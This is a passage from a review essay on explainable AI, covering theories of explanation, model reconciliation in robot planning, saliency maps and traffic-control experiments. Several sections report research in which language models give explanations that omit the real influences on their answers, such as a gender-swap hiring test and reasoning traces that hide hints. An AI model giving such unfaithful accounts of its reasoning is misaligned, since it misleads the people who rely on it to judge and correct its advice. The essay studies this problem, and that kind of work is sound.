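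For Baber and colleagues, such an agent only transmits. Langley's definition ends with the agent's case for its own solution and treats the user's acceptance as alignment. Suppose the driver prefers the coast road because her son gets carsick on the motorway. However many questions she asks, the agent will keep citing the eleven minutes. Langley's definition does let the user ask questions, which a highlighted table does not, but it gives her no way to change the criteria with her answer.

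Another problem is that people's situation models may be causal, while those of machines are more likely to rest on relations such as correlation or similarity. An operator who sees two features highlighted together can easily assume that one causes the other, and then expect the pattern to hold where it does not.

The one-way view persists. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey, collected definitions in which an explanation helps to persuade people to accept a system's suggestions or to "convince the recipient to comply". Omar and AlAhmad (2026), in *A Peircean framework for explainable and human-centred artificial intelligence*, use Charles Peirce's philosophy of inquiry to reach a position similar to Baber's emphasis on challenge. On their account, people interpret an AI system's explanation, check it against evidence, contest it where necessary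 and revise it. Their philosophical argument and worked example add some independent reasoning for the idea of challenge, but no data.

### The scheme applied to existing explanations

Baber and colleagues sort current kinds of AI explanation by the level of relevance they come closest to. LIME stays at the level of features. CREST's guide for developers describes LIME's short list of features as an advantage, because people can hold only about five to nine items in working memory. But the guide also warns that people are very good at inventing a rationale for any combination of features, particularly one that fits a story they already had in mind. An operator may then feel that she and the system agree on relevance when she has invented the system's rationale herself. And since LIME models a single case, her conclusions may not apply to the next one.

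A trading alert shows the features that triggered it, which amount to the system's situation model. Baber and colleagues do not count the alert as an explanation in itself, because its purpose is to prompt the trader to investigate. When a system gathers many such features into charts, an experienced analyst may learn to recognise how a particular kind of fraud looks in them. She is then working with clusters of features, which may well make her faster, but she still cannot see the rules the system used to form the clusters and may assume they resemble the ones she would have used.

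The loan software comes closer to showing beliefs because it shows passes and fails. Baber and colleagues find its written explanation clear and concise, but note that it lacks what is in the right-hand column of their table. An applicant who fell short might want to ask what the decision would be if her outgoings were reduced by a certain sum, as in an example from CREST's guide.

Baber and colleagues place saliency maps of systems trained by reinforcement learning at the level of policy. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, and what it learns is called a policy. Saliency maps of the screen before and after a move in a video game let a viewer guess the system's strategy and form beliefs about what it would do in similar circumstances. The guess may be wrong, since the maps do not show the link between action and reward. Some medical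 systems display the outputs of several algorithms side by side, such as those for one patient's retina, so that a doctor can compare them. Baber and colleagues argue that the doctor must still work out the explanation herself.

Planning systems for robots do best at this kind of explanation. Maria Fox and colleagues proposed "explainable planning" in 2017, in which a person can ask a robot why it chose an action and the robot has to justify the choice. This supports alignment on both the features and the reasons. Rita Borgo and colleagues (2018) built a planner, XAI-PLAN, on the idea that people explain an action partly by considering other actions they might have taken. Model reconciliation, a related method, also represents what the user believes. Even for these systems, Baber and colleagues find that answering "why" need not involve a counter-example, and that alignment has had more attention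 than challenge.

Their survey of systems predates language models that can discuss their advice at length with users. When a user challenges the features or reasons behind its advice, such a model replies at once, often by conceding. The four moves are now easy to build into an interface, and the difficulty is ensuring that the replies are true.

### Guidelines and a user trial

The 2021 report ends with five guidelines. An explanation should give plausible causes that can account for most of the situation, relate to the goals of both parties, suit the explainee, involve the explainee, and support action where action is needed. The 2022 paper keeps these and adds two that follow from the process model. An explanation should also make clear whether it offers a cluster, a belief or a policy, and the explainee should be able to challenge it with counter-examples.

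Some older evidence supports the advice to suit explanations to the explainee. *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support* (2020) includes a study in which people accepted a system's recommendations more readily, and used the system for longer, when the justification matched their own preferences. That is a success for a shop, but for a traffic controller it is a success only if the recommendation was right. Omar and AlAhmad also argue that human-centred design does not mean letting the immediate user's preferences decide what is appropriate. They would include experts and the people the decision affects, such as a loan applicant who never sees the underwriter's screen.

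The Birmingham group tested its own design in *Human-centred explanations for artificial intelligence systems* (2024), published in *Ergonomics* in March 2025. The group started with a formal definition of human-centred explanation and derived an interface in which people state their preferences about a situation and compare them with the preferences behind a computer's recommendation. The design applies Baber's view that an explanation is a conversation about how different answers reflect different preferences. After a user trial, the researchers believed that people could understand how their preferences influence the recommendations and how those preferences might differ from the computer's.

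This modest but useful result suggests that an interface can make a difference in relevance visible, which the process model requires before anyone can negotiate over it. It doesn't show whether the negotiation then produces better decisions. Preferences are also the easiest case for the theory. If a person and a recommender disagree about what matters in a film, the person is right by definition, but a controller's preferences can't settle whether a traffic jam is coming.

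### How much overlap is enough

The process model requires overlap between situation models but includes no way to measure it. The obvious measure is the number of features both parties selected divided by the number either selected. In the ring-road example, suppose the system selects four features (density, inflow, speed and the queue at ramp 9) and the controller selects the same four plus the football match. The overlap is four out of five, or 80 per cent, yet the two disagree about what to do. Conversely, two analysts who share only two features out of ten may agree completely if the decision depends only on those two.

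A better measure of overlap between situation models would give more weight to more relevant features. But the two parties may disagree about how relevant a feature is. The overlap would then depend on whose definition of relevance set the weights, and the two conditions for an explanation would no longer be separate.

The process model sets no threshold for how much overlap an explanation needs. It uses only the word "sufficient" and Clark's idea that understanding has to be good enough for the purpose at hand. On a related question, Baber reports an exact threshold from his group's modelling, which suggests that a person with no other source of information should accept an AI system's recommendation only when its confidence exceeds 94 per cent. Without a threshold for overlap, the theory is hard to refute, because its defenders can always say that the overlap was too small when an explanation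 fails and large enough when one succeeds. To test the claim properly, researchers would have to record what each party selected, and why, before they knew how the decision turned out.

### Levels that run together

The levels of relevance help show that "inflow high" and "inflow this high usually comes before a jam" are different kinds of remark, but they are less reliable as categories. A lending rule such as "decline if outgoings exceed half of income" fits the definition of a policy because it links a condition to an action, but Baber and colleagues classify the loan software under beliefs. They classify saliency maps under policy, though these maps show only features. In their road-traffic example, one entry under belief is that the computer is correct, which is a belief about the computer rather than the traffic.

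Baber and colleagues' treatment of Langley's definition has a similar problem. They assign his criteria for evaluating solutions to the agent's situation model, even though these criteria express the agent's goals, which they themselves group with relevance.

"Belief" is the least settled of the terms. The 2021 report defines it as a reason why a cluster occurs. The 2022 paper describes it as something that allows predictions, and later equates it with a causal model. The difference matters because a system that has learned a correlation can predict very well without representing any cause, which is where the authors say machines differ from people. If a belief is whatever supports predictions, such a system has beliefs that an operator can compare with her own. If a belief has to be causal, many systems have none and can never meet the requirement that operator and system hold compatible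 beliefs. The looser definition makes the theory usable and fits a traffic forecast well enough, but it allows two parties to hold compatible beliefs, in the sense of making the same prediction, for entirely different reasons.

### When the stated reasons are not the real ones

None of the seven guidelines requires an explanation to be accurate about the system. Baber and colleagues' doubts about saliency maps show that they know of this problem, but the process model does not address it. The model compares the relevance that the explainee and the explainer assign to features, and assumes that the reasons the explainer states are the actual reasons for its decision.

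Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. The output alone reveals little about how the model reached it. Rizzo and colleagues give the example of a model that can tell zebras from salmon by their stripes and gills, or by the savanna and the river behind them, and give the same answers either way. They regard plausibility as important but dispensable, particularly in medicine, and faithfulness as necessary. Several of Baber's guidelines promote plausibility.

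In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. In 100 trials, it chose the woman 74 per cent of the time, and its explanations cited age, skills and character. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, the model chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations never mentioned gender. A hiring manager who read that the chosen candidate had excellent problem-solving skills might well agree that skills were the right feature and that they mattered for the job. Every condition in the process model would then seem to hold, even though the explanation had little to do with the choice.

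Matton and colleagues measured how faithfully a model's explanations reflect the concepts that influence its answers. They estimated the causal effect of each concept in a question by changing or removing it and measuring how far the model's distribution of answers shifted. They also recorded how often the explanations implied that the concept had influenced the answer. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two, so a model scores near 1 if its explanations mention concepts in proportion to their influence. On 30 questions from medical licensing exams, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30, with wide margins of error.

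In one of these questions, a 19-year-old woman with signs of an eating disorder collapses at cheerleading practice and later refuses fluids and meals. Claude's explanations nearly always mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, but never her mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect on its answers. A doctor would find the stated reasons sensible, and could spend time reaching agreement with the system about two features that hardly affected its answers.

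Those models have since been superseded, and the newer ones do better on some measures. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) examined cases in which a hint had influenced a model's answer and counted how often the working acknowledged the hint. The rate across twelve models was 69.7 per cent, and individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. A different scoring method gave an average of 82.6 per cent, so the figure depends a good deal on what counts as an acknowledgement. By the stricter count, an operator who read the working would miss a real influence in about three cases out of ten.

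Tests with hints have a weakness, in that they only work on models that fall for the hint, and capable models increasingly do not. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use another approach. If an explanation reveals how a model decides, it should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. Their observers were five other language models. Each saw a question and the answer that the model under test had given, such as whether a certain patient has heart disease, and predicted the answer for a real patient who differed in at most two features. It made the prediction once without the model's explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

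(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the score is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30 per cent. Mayne and colleagues found scores from 11 to 37 per cent across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. A model's own explanations also helped 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more than explanations of the same answer by a model from another family. The advantage is small, but it counts against the assumption that a deep network can have no access to its own processes.

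The same study found that 5 to 15 per cent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. The figure for GPT-5.2 was 7.7 per cent. In one misleading case from GPT-5.2, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

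Most of the failures were less dramatic, and Mayne and colleagues attributed them mainly to the difficulty of describing complicated reasoning. They were also hard to foresee. When the models predicted whether breast cancer would return, the degree of malignancy influenced their answers most, but changing it made misleading explanations no more likely. Misleading explanations were nearly twice as likely when the change was to whether the patient had received radiation therapy, so a doctor who checked the explanations only against the degree of malignancy would have found nothing wrong.

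These scores also approximate the measure of overlap that the process model lacks. An operator who has grasped the system's definition of relevance should be able to predict its advice in a slightly different case. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests this kind of prediction with human users as well as language models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its findings as positive. However, prediction measures whether the operator understands the system's reasons, and she may understand them but still think they are bad.

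The theory must therefore also require that the relevance stated in the explanation match the relevance that produced the recommendation. Otherwise, the operator aligns with reasoning the system did not use. The harm from a mismatch depends on what she wants from the explanation. If an AI system suggests that the boxes hold drugs and gives the conflicting labels as its reason, an analyst can check the labels and order the forensic test, and both are worth doing even if the system reached its suggestion in some other way. But if she is deciding how far to trust the system on the next case, or whether it would have advised the same for a different suspect, agreeing with an invented reason doesn't help her. It may be worse than having no explanation, because she could wrongly think she understands the system.

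Challenging an explanation, which Baber and colleagues find neglected, offers some protection. An operator can ask a language model a what-if question, but she will get another fluent account of its reasons, which may be no truer than the last. She can instead test the system's behaviour directly by changing the feature and running the case again to see whether the advice changes, as Matton and colleagues did with the two nurses. However, she has to think of the right feature to change, and some models answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so she may have to run the case several times before she can attribute a changed answer to the feature.

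## Formal models: explaining to someone whose beliefs differ

Baber and colleagues require operator and system to agree sufficiently, but do not say how much agreement is sufficient. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) had already given an exact answer for systems in automated planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions for reaching a goal. They treat an explanation as a set of corrections to a person's beliefs. The explanation is sufficient once the system's plan is also the best plan according to the person's corrected beliefs.

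In this work, a model describes a task by listing the starting situation, the goal and the available actions, along with each action's requirements, effects and cost. The system holds its own model and an estimate of the human's. Planning programs had long justified their plans using only their own model, a practice Chakraborti and colleagues call a soliloquy.

### A robot that takes the longer corridor

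Suppose a robot in a damaged building has to get from the lobby to a laboratory. A commander outside follows it on a map that predates the damage. There are four possible routes.

| Route | Time | Commander's map | Robot's map |
|---|---|---|---|
| North corridor | 4 minutes | Open | Full of rubble |
| Service tunnel | 5 minutes | Behind a locked door | Door open, tunnel flooded |
| South corridor | 7 minutes | Open | Open |
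| West stairs | 12 minutes | Open | Full of rubble |

The robot takes the south corridor, and the commander, who expected it to go north, asks why. Her map differs from the robot's in four facts: the rubble in the north corridor, the open tunnel door, the flood and the rubble on the stairs. The robot could send her all four, but the rubble in the north corridor is enough to explain its choice. Once she knows about it, the south corridor is the best route left on her map, because she still thinks the tunnel is locked and the stairs take longer.

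To put this formally, let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π according to model M, and C\*(M) the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. If π is the robot's plan and M′ is the human's model after the corrections, the explanation is complete when

C(π, M′) = C\*(M′)

Before the robot's message, its plan took seven minutes on the commander's map and the fastest plan took four. After the message, both take seven. Chakraborti and colleagues count a set of corrections as an explanation only if it narrows this gap. The rubble on the west stairs is real, but telling her about it would leave the gap at three minutes, so by their definition it would not be an explanation.

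A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of corrections to the human's model that makes the robot's plan the best one in that model. A program can find one by trying corrections singly, then in larger combinations, and working out the best plan in the corrected model each time. It stops the first time the robot's plan is best.

A later fact can overturn such an explanation. Suppose a caretaker correctly tells the commander by radio that the tunnel door is open. She hasn't heard about the flood, so the five-minute tunnel now looks better to her than the south corridor, and the robot again seems to be making a mistake. An explanation is monotonic if no further fact from the robot's model can overturn it. Here the smallest monotonic explanation contains two facts, the rubble in the north corridor and the flood. Once she knows both, learning about the open door or the blocked stairs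 can't change her mind about the robot's choice.

The method also handles mistaken beliefs about what actions do. In the original example, a robot called Fetch has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm automatically lowers the torso. Someone who expects Fetch to just drive off needs to be told only that driving requires a tucked arm. If she later learns that driving also requires a lowered torso, she will think the plan lacks a step, because she doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso too.

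### An exact meaning for relevance

On this definition, a difference in belief is relevant only if it affects which plan is best. This avoids the problem with counting shared features. After the one-fact explanation, the commander and the robot still disagree about three of the original four facts, but they agree about the route. The definition also implies that a fact may be relevant only in combination with others. The flood makes no difference while the commander believes the door is locked, but it matters once she hears that the door is open.

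How much a system can leave out depends on the task. Chakraborti and colleagues made simulated human models by deleting parts of the correct model. In a block-stacking task with ten differences between the two models, the smallest complete explanations contained two or three corrections and the smallest monotonic ones three to five. In a delivery task with five differences, every explanation needed at least four corrections. Finding the smallest set of corrections can also be slow. For one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten.

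The definition requires identifying the best plan. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that no algorithm can do this in general for systems that mix continuous change with discrete events, as traffic does when the lights change. It also questions whether explanations need optimal plans. A controller usually wants to know only why the recommendation is better than the one or two alternatives she had in mind, which is easier to show than optimality.

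Counting corrections also ignores how hard each one is to accept. *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (2020) contrasts its goal, the smallest explanation, with theories of belief revision, which try to preserve as much as possible of what a person already believes. If the smallest explanation is best, one fact that overturns a belief held for twenty years is better than two facts that fit with it. There may also be several smallest explanations, and according to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), people value some of them more than others even when they are equivalent in theory. A designer can weight each correction, but then has to find out what the weights should be for the people who will use the system.

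### Tests on rescue maps

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in a second paper titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, tested the idea on people, using maps of a building with rubble in some passages. In the first experiment, students played the robot and justified 12 routes to a teammate by correcting the teammate's map. Twelve students only had to show that each route would work and was the best available, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. Ten others were also told to use as little information as they could, and they mostly produced minimally complete explanations. So people can find the short explanation, but they don't necessarily prefer it when the maps are small and there is no time pressure.

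The students tended to agree that the corrections were necessary, but were less sure that they were sufficient. Some added notes comparing the cost of the route with that of the alternatives. The theory leaves this comparison to the listener because it assumes she can plan as well as the robot.

In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander. They looked at 12 routes and judged whether each was the best possible or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. The large majority of those who asked then judged the route correctly. However, there was no comparison group without explanations, and the robot's corrections were always true. The result shows that people can understand explanations of this kind, but not whether they would notice a false one.

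A robot can avoid explaining itself by doing what the human expects, but this can mean taking a much worse route. In the same experiment, the robot's own best route had an average plan cost of 5.5 units, and the smallest explanation for it contained 2.5 corrections on average. A compromise route raised the plan cost to 8.5 and needed one correction. The route that the human expected needed none, but its plan cost was 16, nearly three times that of the best route. People still asked for an explanation of the expected route about a third of the time, although it was the best one on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues put this down partly to a scoring system that rewarded caution and partly to the effort of working out the best route oneself. An operator whose beliefs are all correct may therefore still need an explanation, which the formal definition doesn't allow for.

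### How people read a saliency map

Model reconciliation suits systems that store their knowledge as separate facts, from which an explanation can select corrections. A neural network that labels photographs does not store its knowledge this way. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) instead gives a formal model of the person receiving the explanation. It proposes that people start by expecting an AI system to decide as they would. When shown a saliency map, they then compare it with the map they would have drawn to justify each possible answer, and shift their prediction towards the answer whose map looks most similar.

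Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, turns this into a prediction:

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) · P(c | x) ÷ Σ p(e | c′, x) · P(c′ | x)

Here x is the photograph, e is the saliency map and c is a label that the AI might give. P(c | x) is how likely the person thinks that label is before seeing the map, and p(e | c, x) is how likely she would have been to offer this map as her own reason for the label. The sum runs over all the available labels, so that the probabilities add up to one.

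The remaining step is to get from similarity to likelihood. Yang and colleagues score the similarity s between the two maps from 0 to 1, according to how far their highlighted regions overlap. They then set

p(e | c, x) = λ · exp(−λ(1 − s))

so that the likelihood falls quickly as the maps become less alike. The exponential shape comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard's work on how people generalise from one thing to another. The number λ controls how quickly the likelihood falls, and is the only quantity that the researchers fitted to the answers they wanted to predict.

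Suppose a photograph shows a toaster with a feather beside it, and the AI has called it either "toaster" or "quill". A viewer thinks "toaster" is 80 per cent likely, since that is what she would say. She then sees a saliency map that highlights the feather. The map's similarity to the one she would have drawn for "toaster" is 0.2, and to the one for "quill" 0.9. With λ set arbitrarily to 4, and omitting the leading factor λ, which cancels, the likelihoods are exp(−4 × 0.8), or 0.04, for "toaster" and exp(−4 × 0.1), or 0.67, for "quill". Multiplying by her starting beliefs gives 0.033 for "toaster" and 0.134 for "quill". She now thinks it is 80 per cent likely (0.134 ÷ 0.167) that the AI said "quill".

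If the map had been equally similar to both of her imagined drawings, her belief would not have changed, however accurate the map was. And if the AI had correctly answered "toaster" because of some pattern in the feather, the same map would have misled her.

### The experiment with 89 photographs

Yang and colleagues tested the theory on an image classifier, ResNet-50, which had labelled 30 photographs correctly and 59 wrongly. Participants chose which of two labels they thought it had given. Of these participants, 41 saw only the photographs and 46 also saw saliency maps. To find out which maps people would have drawn, the researchers asked 65 other participants to outline the regions that mattered for the correct label, and another 72 to do so for the wrong label.

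Without a saliency map, people predicted 73 per cent of the time that the AI would choose the correct label, which fits the idea that they projected their own judgement onto it. When the AI was wrong, the maps raised the share of people who predicted its answer from 33 to 47 per cent, still slightly below the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two labels. When the AI was right, the share fell from 86 to 83 per cent with the maps. On 33 of the 89 photographs, people predicted the AI's answer less well with the map than without it.

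The theory's predictions for each photograph correlated strongly with what people did (0.86, where 1 is perfect). Some of that success comes from the starting expectations, which the researchers had measured in the group without maps. Adding the saliency maps reliably improved on those expectations, which is a fairer test of the theory. The predictions became worse when the researchers replaced their measure of similarity with a simple pixel-by-pixel difference.

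The researchers compared each saliency map with the average of many people's drawings. They left out participants whose drawings were far from the average, reasoning that they were probably not paying attention. This removed 95 of the 160 people who had outlined the correct label. The theory therefore predicts what a typical viewer will conclude. An operator with specialist knowledge who looks at an unusual part of a scan for a good reason would have her own imagined map, and nobody has shown that the formula works for her.

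The theory also covers only images so far. Two newer models deal with other forms of explanation. *CoAX* (Lim, 2026) simulates how people use feature-importance scores when they try to predict an AI's decision from tabular data. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) compares how people reason with decision rules and with weighted factors. Both describe several strategies people might use, whereas Yang and colleagues describe one.

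### Finding out what the human believes

Both approaches need an estimate of someone's beliefs. Chakraborti and colleagues assumed in 2017 that the robot already had one, but noted that in practice it would have to learn it. Yang and colleagues got theirs by asking people to draw, and acknowledged that this limits how widely the theory can be applied.

*Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) presents a method that does without the estimate. It learns from people's reactions which explanations stop a robot's behaviour from seeming inexplicable. Its test with 45 crowd workers deliberately set aside differences in what users know, though these matter most between an operator and a system.

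Another approach is to learn a person's beliefs by arguing with her. The program in Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2025), *Does Your AI Agent Get You?*, starts by treating every possible set of beliefs as equally likely. After each argument, it shifts probability towards the sets that fit, by an amount that depends on how convincing the user found the argument. It also learns how far each person tends to exaggerate or play down her confidence. In a test, 184 people discussed with a chatbot whether a fictional venue would suit a company event. From the second to the fourth round, the program predicted people's views better than a version with the same settings for everyone, but in the fifth round the difference was too small to be reliable. Users had to rate every argument on a five-point scale and pick their replies from a menu, and a traffic controller could hardly do this while a jam is forming.

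A language model can sometimes infer what a user believes from an ordinary question. Someone who asks why a robot can't pick up the greenish cup evidently believes that there is such a cup and that the robot can see it. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a wheelchair-mounted robot arm for people with severe motor impairments. A language model identifies the object and the action in the question and looks for them in the robot's records. If the robot's list of objects in view doesn't include a green mug, that is the difference to explain, and the system doesn't need to estimate the user's other beliefs.

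In tests on 40 prepared episodes, the system correctly explained every case in which the robot had failed to locate an object. It was right 79 per cent of the time when an action was impossible for another reason, such as a cupboard that the robot wrongly believed was shut. Some errors came from the robot's labels, such as "ikea_bagganas", the product name it used for a kitchen cabinet, which the language model sometimes misinterpreted as a bag. A short dictionary of such terms raised the figure to 92 per cent. The language model was a small one from 2025, so a current one might well do better. No users have yet tried the system in a study.

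Language models may be poor at finding out what someone believes by asking. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used a game in which a persuader chooses which facts to reveal so that a listener will prefer one of three policies. The listener lacks four facts. Learning two of them would win the listener over to the persuader's policy, but learning all four would lead to a different choice. When the listener was a program that responded only to relevant facts, OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, did very well if it could see what the listener knew and wanted, but no better than chance if it had to find this out by asking. People did moderately well in both conditions.

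With human listeners, however, o3 was more persuasive than the human persuaders, most clearly when it could see the listener's beliefs. Moore and colleagues suggest that it succeeded through rhetoric, without working out what the listener thought. Newer models may be better at asking listeners what they think, but the result is a reason to be careful about judging explanations by whether operators accept them. The game also shows what can go wrong when the two sides want different things. The persuader's two facts are like an explanation that is complete but not monotonic, because another fact would overturn it, and the listener would have wanted to know that fact.

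### When the human is right

Suppose the commander knows that a crew cleared the north corridor ten minutes ago, but the robot doesn't, and it tells her that the corridor is full of rubble. If she believes it, the south corridor becomes the best route on her map, the explanation meets the definition of completeness, and the robot wastes three minutes. Chakraborti and colleagues (2017) mention that the human could negotiate instead, for example to change the robot's model, but their algorithms only change the human's. Every correction must agree with the robot's own model, which rules out deliberate lies but not honest mistakes.

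Yang and colleagues' theory fits this case better because it concerns only what the person believes about the AI. The viewer can conclude that the AI's label was "quill" and still believe that the photograph shows a toaster. This is good for an operator whose job includes catching errors, though the theory doesn't cover how she might correct the AI.

An operator can question the system more freely in a dialogue. *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) presents a dialogue in which the human can ask for reasons and refute them, much as in the challenge moves that Baber and colleagues describe. The system needs no prior estimate of the human's beliefs. In a test, 97 people had to find out why a household robot was offline. Those who received one explanation answered an average of 0.30 out of four test questions correctly, while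 those who could challenge the robot by choosing from four ready-made questions averaged 2.60.

The gap is very large, but each test question had four options and random guessing would have scored 1, so the people who scored 0.30 must have been drawn towards particular wrong answers. The dialogue also gave more information than the single explanation, so the study can't separate the benefit of arguing back from the benefit of hearing more.

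Vasileiou and colleagues prove that every dialogue of this kind succeeds, but by success they mean that the human can derive the system's decision from the system's reasons. The formal procedure removes any of her beliefs that conflict with those reasons. She can disagree with the decision once she understands it, but her objections never change the system's beliefs, so the robot would still go south even if the commander refuted the claim about the rubble.

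Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, drop the assumption that either the human or the robot starts out right. When the human interrupts or does something the robot did not expect, a language model infers which of them lacks a fact and supplies it. If the human lacked it, she restates it in her own words, which gives evidence of understanding that a click on "accept" does not. The paper describes a planned experiment about preparing a dinner party but reports no results. Each side's knowledge in the experiment is incomplete but never false, so it would not test what happens when their beliefs contradict each other.

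Besch and colleagues' wheelchair robot does let the user correct it. If it explains that it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that the drawer is closed, and the system changes its record. If the user mentions an object missing from its record, the robot first checks the camera image and may suggest a better viewing position, but if that fails it adds the object on the user's word. Trusting the user is reasonable when they are sitting in front of the drawer. In a control room, the operator may be the one with the outdated map, and a system that always deferred to her would be as unreliable as one that never did. To settle their disagreement about the north corridor, the robot and the commander would have to compare where each got its information about the rubble and which report is more recent, and none of these models represents the source or time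 of a report.

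## Laboratory experiments: traffic control and fraud detection

The commander and the robot know that they disagree about the north corridor, but an operator may not know that anything is wrong. A recommendation can be correct for the data it is based on even when those data come from the wrong place, and the operator will find this out only by checking.

Natan Morar, a doctoral student of Chris Baber's at Birmingham, ran the most direct tests of whether people do check. *Coping with Unreliable Automation* (Morar, 2018) reports three experiments on ramp metering, the control of traffic lights that let cars onto a main road. The experiments were part of a European project to add automatic ramp control to the ring road at Grenoble, France. Until then the lights had followed a timetable, and the controllers could only switch them on or off. Under the new system a computer would adjust the rate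 at which cars were let on, and the controllers would have to notice its mistakes. Sensors under the road might fail, for instance, or a slow calculation might leave the screen showing one ramp while the recommendation concerned another.

### How to do a trial

In the first experiment, the screen had four panels. One was a diagram of 17 ramps and another was a map of the area around one ramp. The third graphed how many cars were waiting at a ramp and how fast the lights were letting them through, with the largest bubbles marking the latest readings. The last showed the computer's suggestion and two buttons, "accept" and "challenge".

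Participants had to check that all four panels referred to the same ramp number. If they did not, the right response was to challenge, whatever the suggestion. If they did, the participant found the largest bubbles on the graph and worked out the correct action:

| | Few cars waiting | Many cars waiting |
|---|---|---|
| High rate | Decrease the rate | Leave it unchanged |
| Low rate | Leave it unchanged | Increase the rate |

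The participant accepted the suggestion if it matched this action and challenged it otherwise.

Suppose the diagram, the map and the suggestion to increase the rate all refer to ramp 9, but the graph is for ramp 6. The graph's largest bubbles are at the lower right, where many cars are waiting and few are getting through, so an increase looks sensible. The participant should still challenge the suggestion, because the graph gives no information about the queue at ramp 9.

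### The mistake most students made

Each participant did 32 trials, eight of each of four kinds. The kinds differed in whether the suggestion fitted the graph and whether the panels showed the same ramp. The correct response was "accept" only in the eight trials where both were true.

Three professional controllers from Grenoble scored 97, 100 and 97 per cent, so none made more than one mistake. These scores mainly show that a careful person can follow the rules. Morar took them as confirmation that the task was realistic, but setting ramp rates had never been part of the controllers' job.

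Seventeen engineering students also took part, and Morar excluded one who had misunderstood the task. Three of the other 16 did as well as the controllers. The remaining 13 scored below 95 per cent, and the lowest score was 69 per cent. They were generally good at rejecting suggestions that did not fit the graph. They went wrong when the suggestion fitted the graph but the panels showed different ramps. On average they got one of the eight trials of this kind right.

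The breakdown is more informative than the total score. Someone who read the graph perfectly but never looked at a ramp number would score 75 per cent, and so would someone who challenged everything. The trials with both faults don't show who had noticed the ramp numbers, because a wrong suggestion was reason enough to challenge, and "challenge", like "reject" in the ring-road example, didn't record the reason.

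Morar also recorded where seven of the students looked, five from the weaker group and two from the stronger. The five weaker students spent a much larger share of their time on the graph than on the map or the diagram, while the two stronger students divided their time about equally among these three panels. In both groups, though, students typically looked at all or nearly all of the panels. The weaker students had apparently looked at the ramp numbers without using them.

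This is only suggestive because so few people took part. Morar also inferred that the stronger students adapted their search to the trial, because they switched between panels seven times before correctly accepting a suggestion and only twice before wrongly accepting one. But the three stronger students made one mistake between them in 96 trials, so the figure for wrong acceptances can come from at most one trial.

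Morar suggests that the weaker students expected the computer to fail at the hard part, working out the rate, rather than the easy part, using data from the right ramp. He also compares them with radiologists who stop searching a scan once they have found one abnormality. Either explanation could be true, but some students may not have taken in the instruction to compare ramp numbers, since they had only two practice trials.

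Whatever the cause, an explanation such as "density high, inflow high" would not have helped these students. They could have compared it with the graph, found it correct, and accepted advice based on the wrong ramp. To catch the mistake, they needed to know which ramp the readings came from.

### Asking for reasons

The second experiment drew on research into how pairs of people make decisions. Bahrami and colleagues (2010) found that two people looking for a visual target do better together than either does alone if they are about equally good at it and can discuss how confident they are. If one is much worse, the pair does worse than its better member would alone. Morar wanted to know whether this also holds when one member of the pair is a computer. Instead of a discussion, he had both the person and the computer give reasons on some trials.

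He recruited 23 undergraduates and analysed the results of the 19 who attempted every part. Each was due to complete 128 trials, 16 for each combination of three factors: whether the computer's reliability was 25 or 81 per cent, whether both sides gave reasons, and whether the participant answered before or after seeing the computer's suggestion. Once both answers were in, participants chose either their own or the computer's as the final one. They received no feedback on their performance.

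Morar chose two widely separated levels of reliability, one above and one below 70 per cent. An earlier review had found that people often did worse with an aid below that level than with no aid. But he used an unusual definition of reliability, counting the computer as reliable on a trial only if its suggestion was correct and all the panels showed the same ramp.

| Trials in each set of 16 | "25% reliable" | "81% reliable" |
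|---|---|---|
| Suggestion correct, same ramp | 4 | 13 |
| Suggestion correct, different ramps | 4 | 1 |
| Suggestion wrong, same ramp | 4 | 1 |
| Suggestion wrong, different ramps | 4 | 1 |

Counting only the suggestion, as is usual, would give figures of 50 and 87.5 per cent. Morar's stricter count makes sense for a control room, where a suggestion that happens to fit the wrong ramp's data is useless, but it makes the results hard to compare with those of other experiments.

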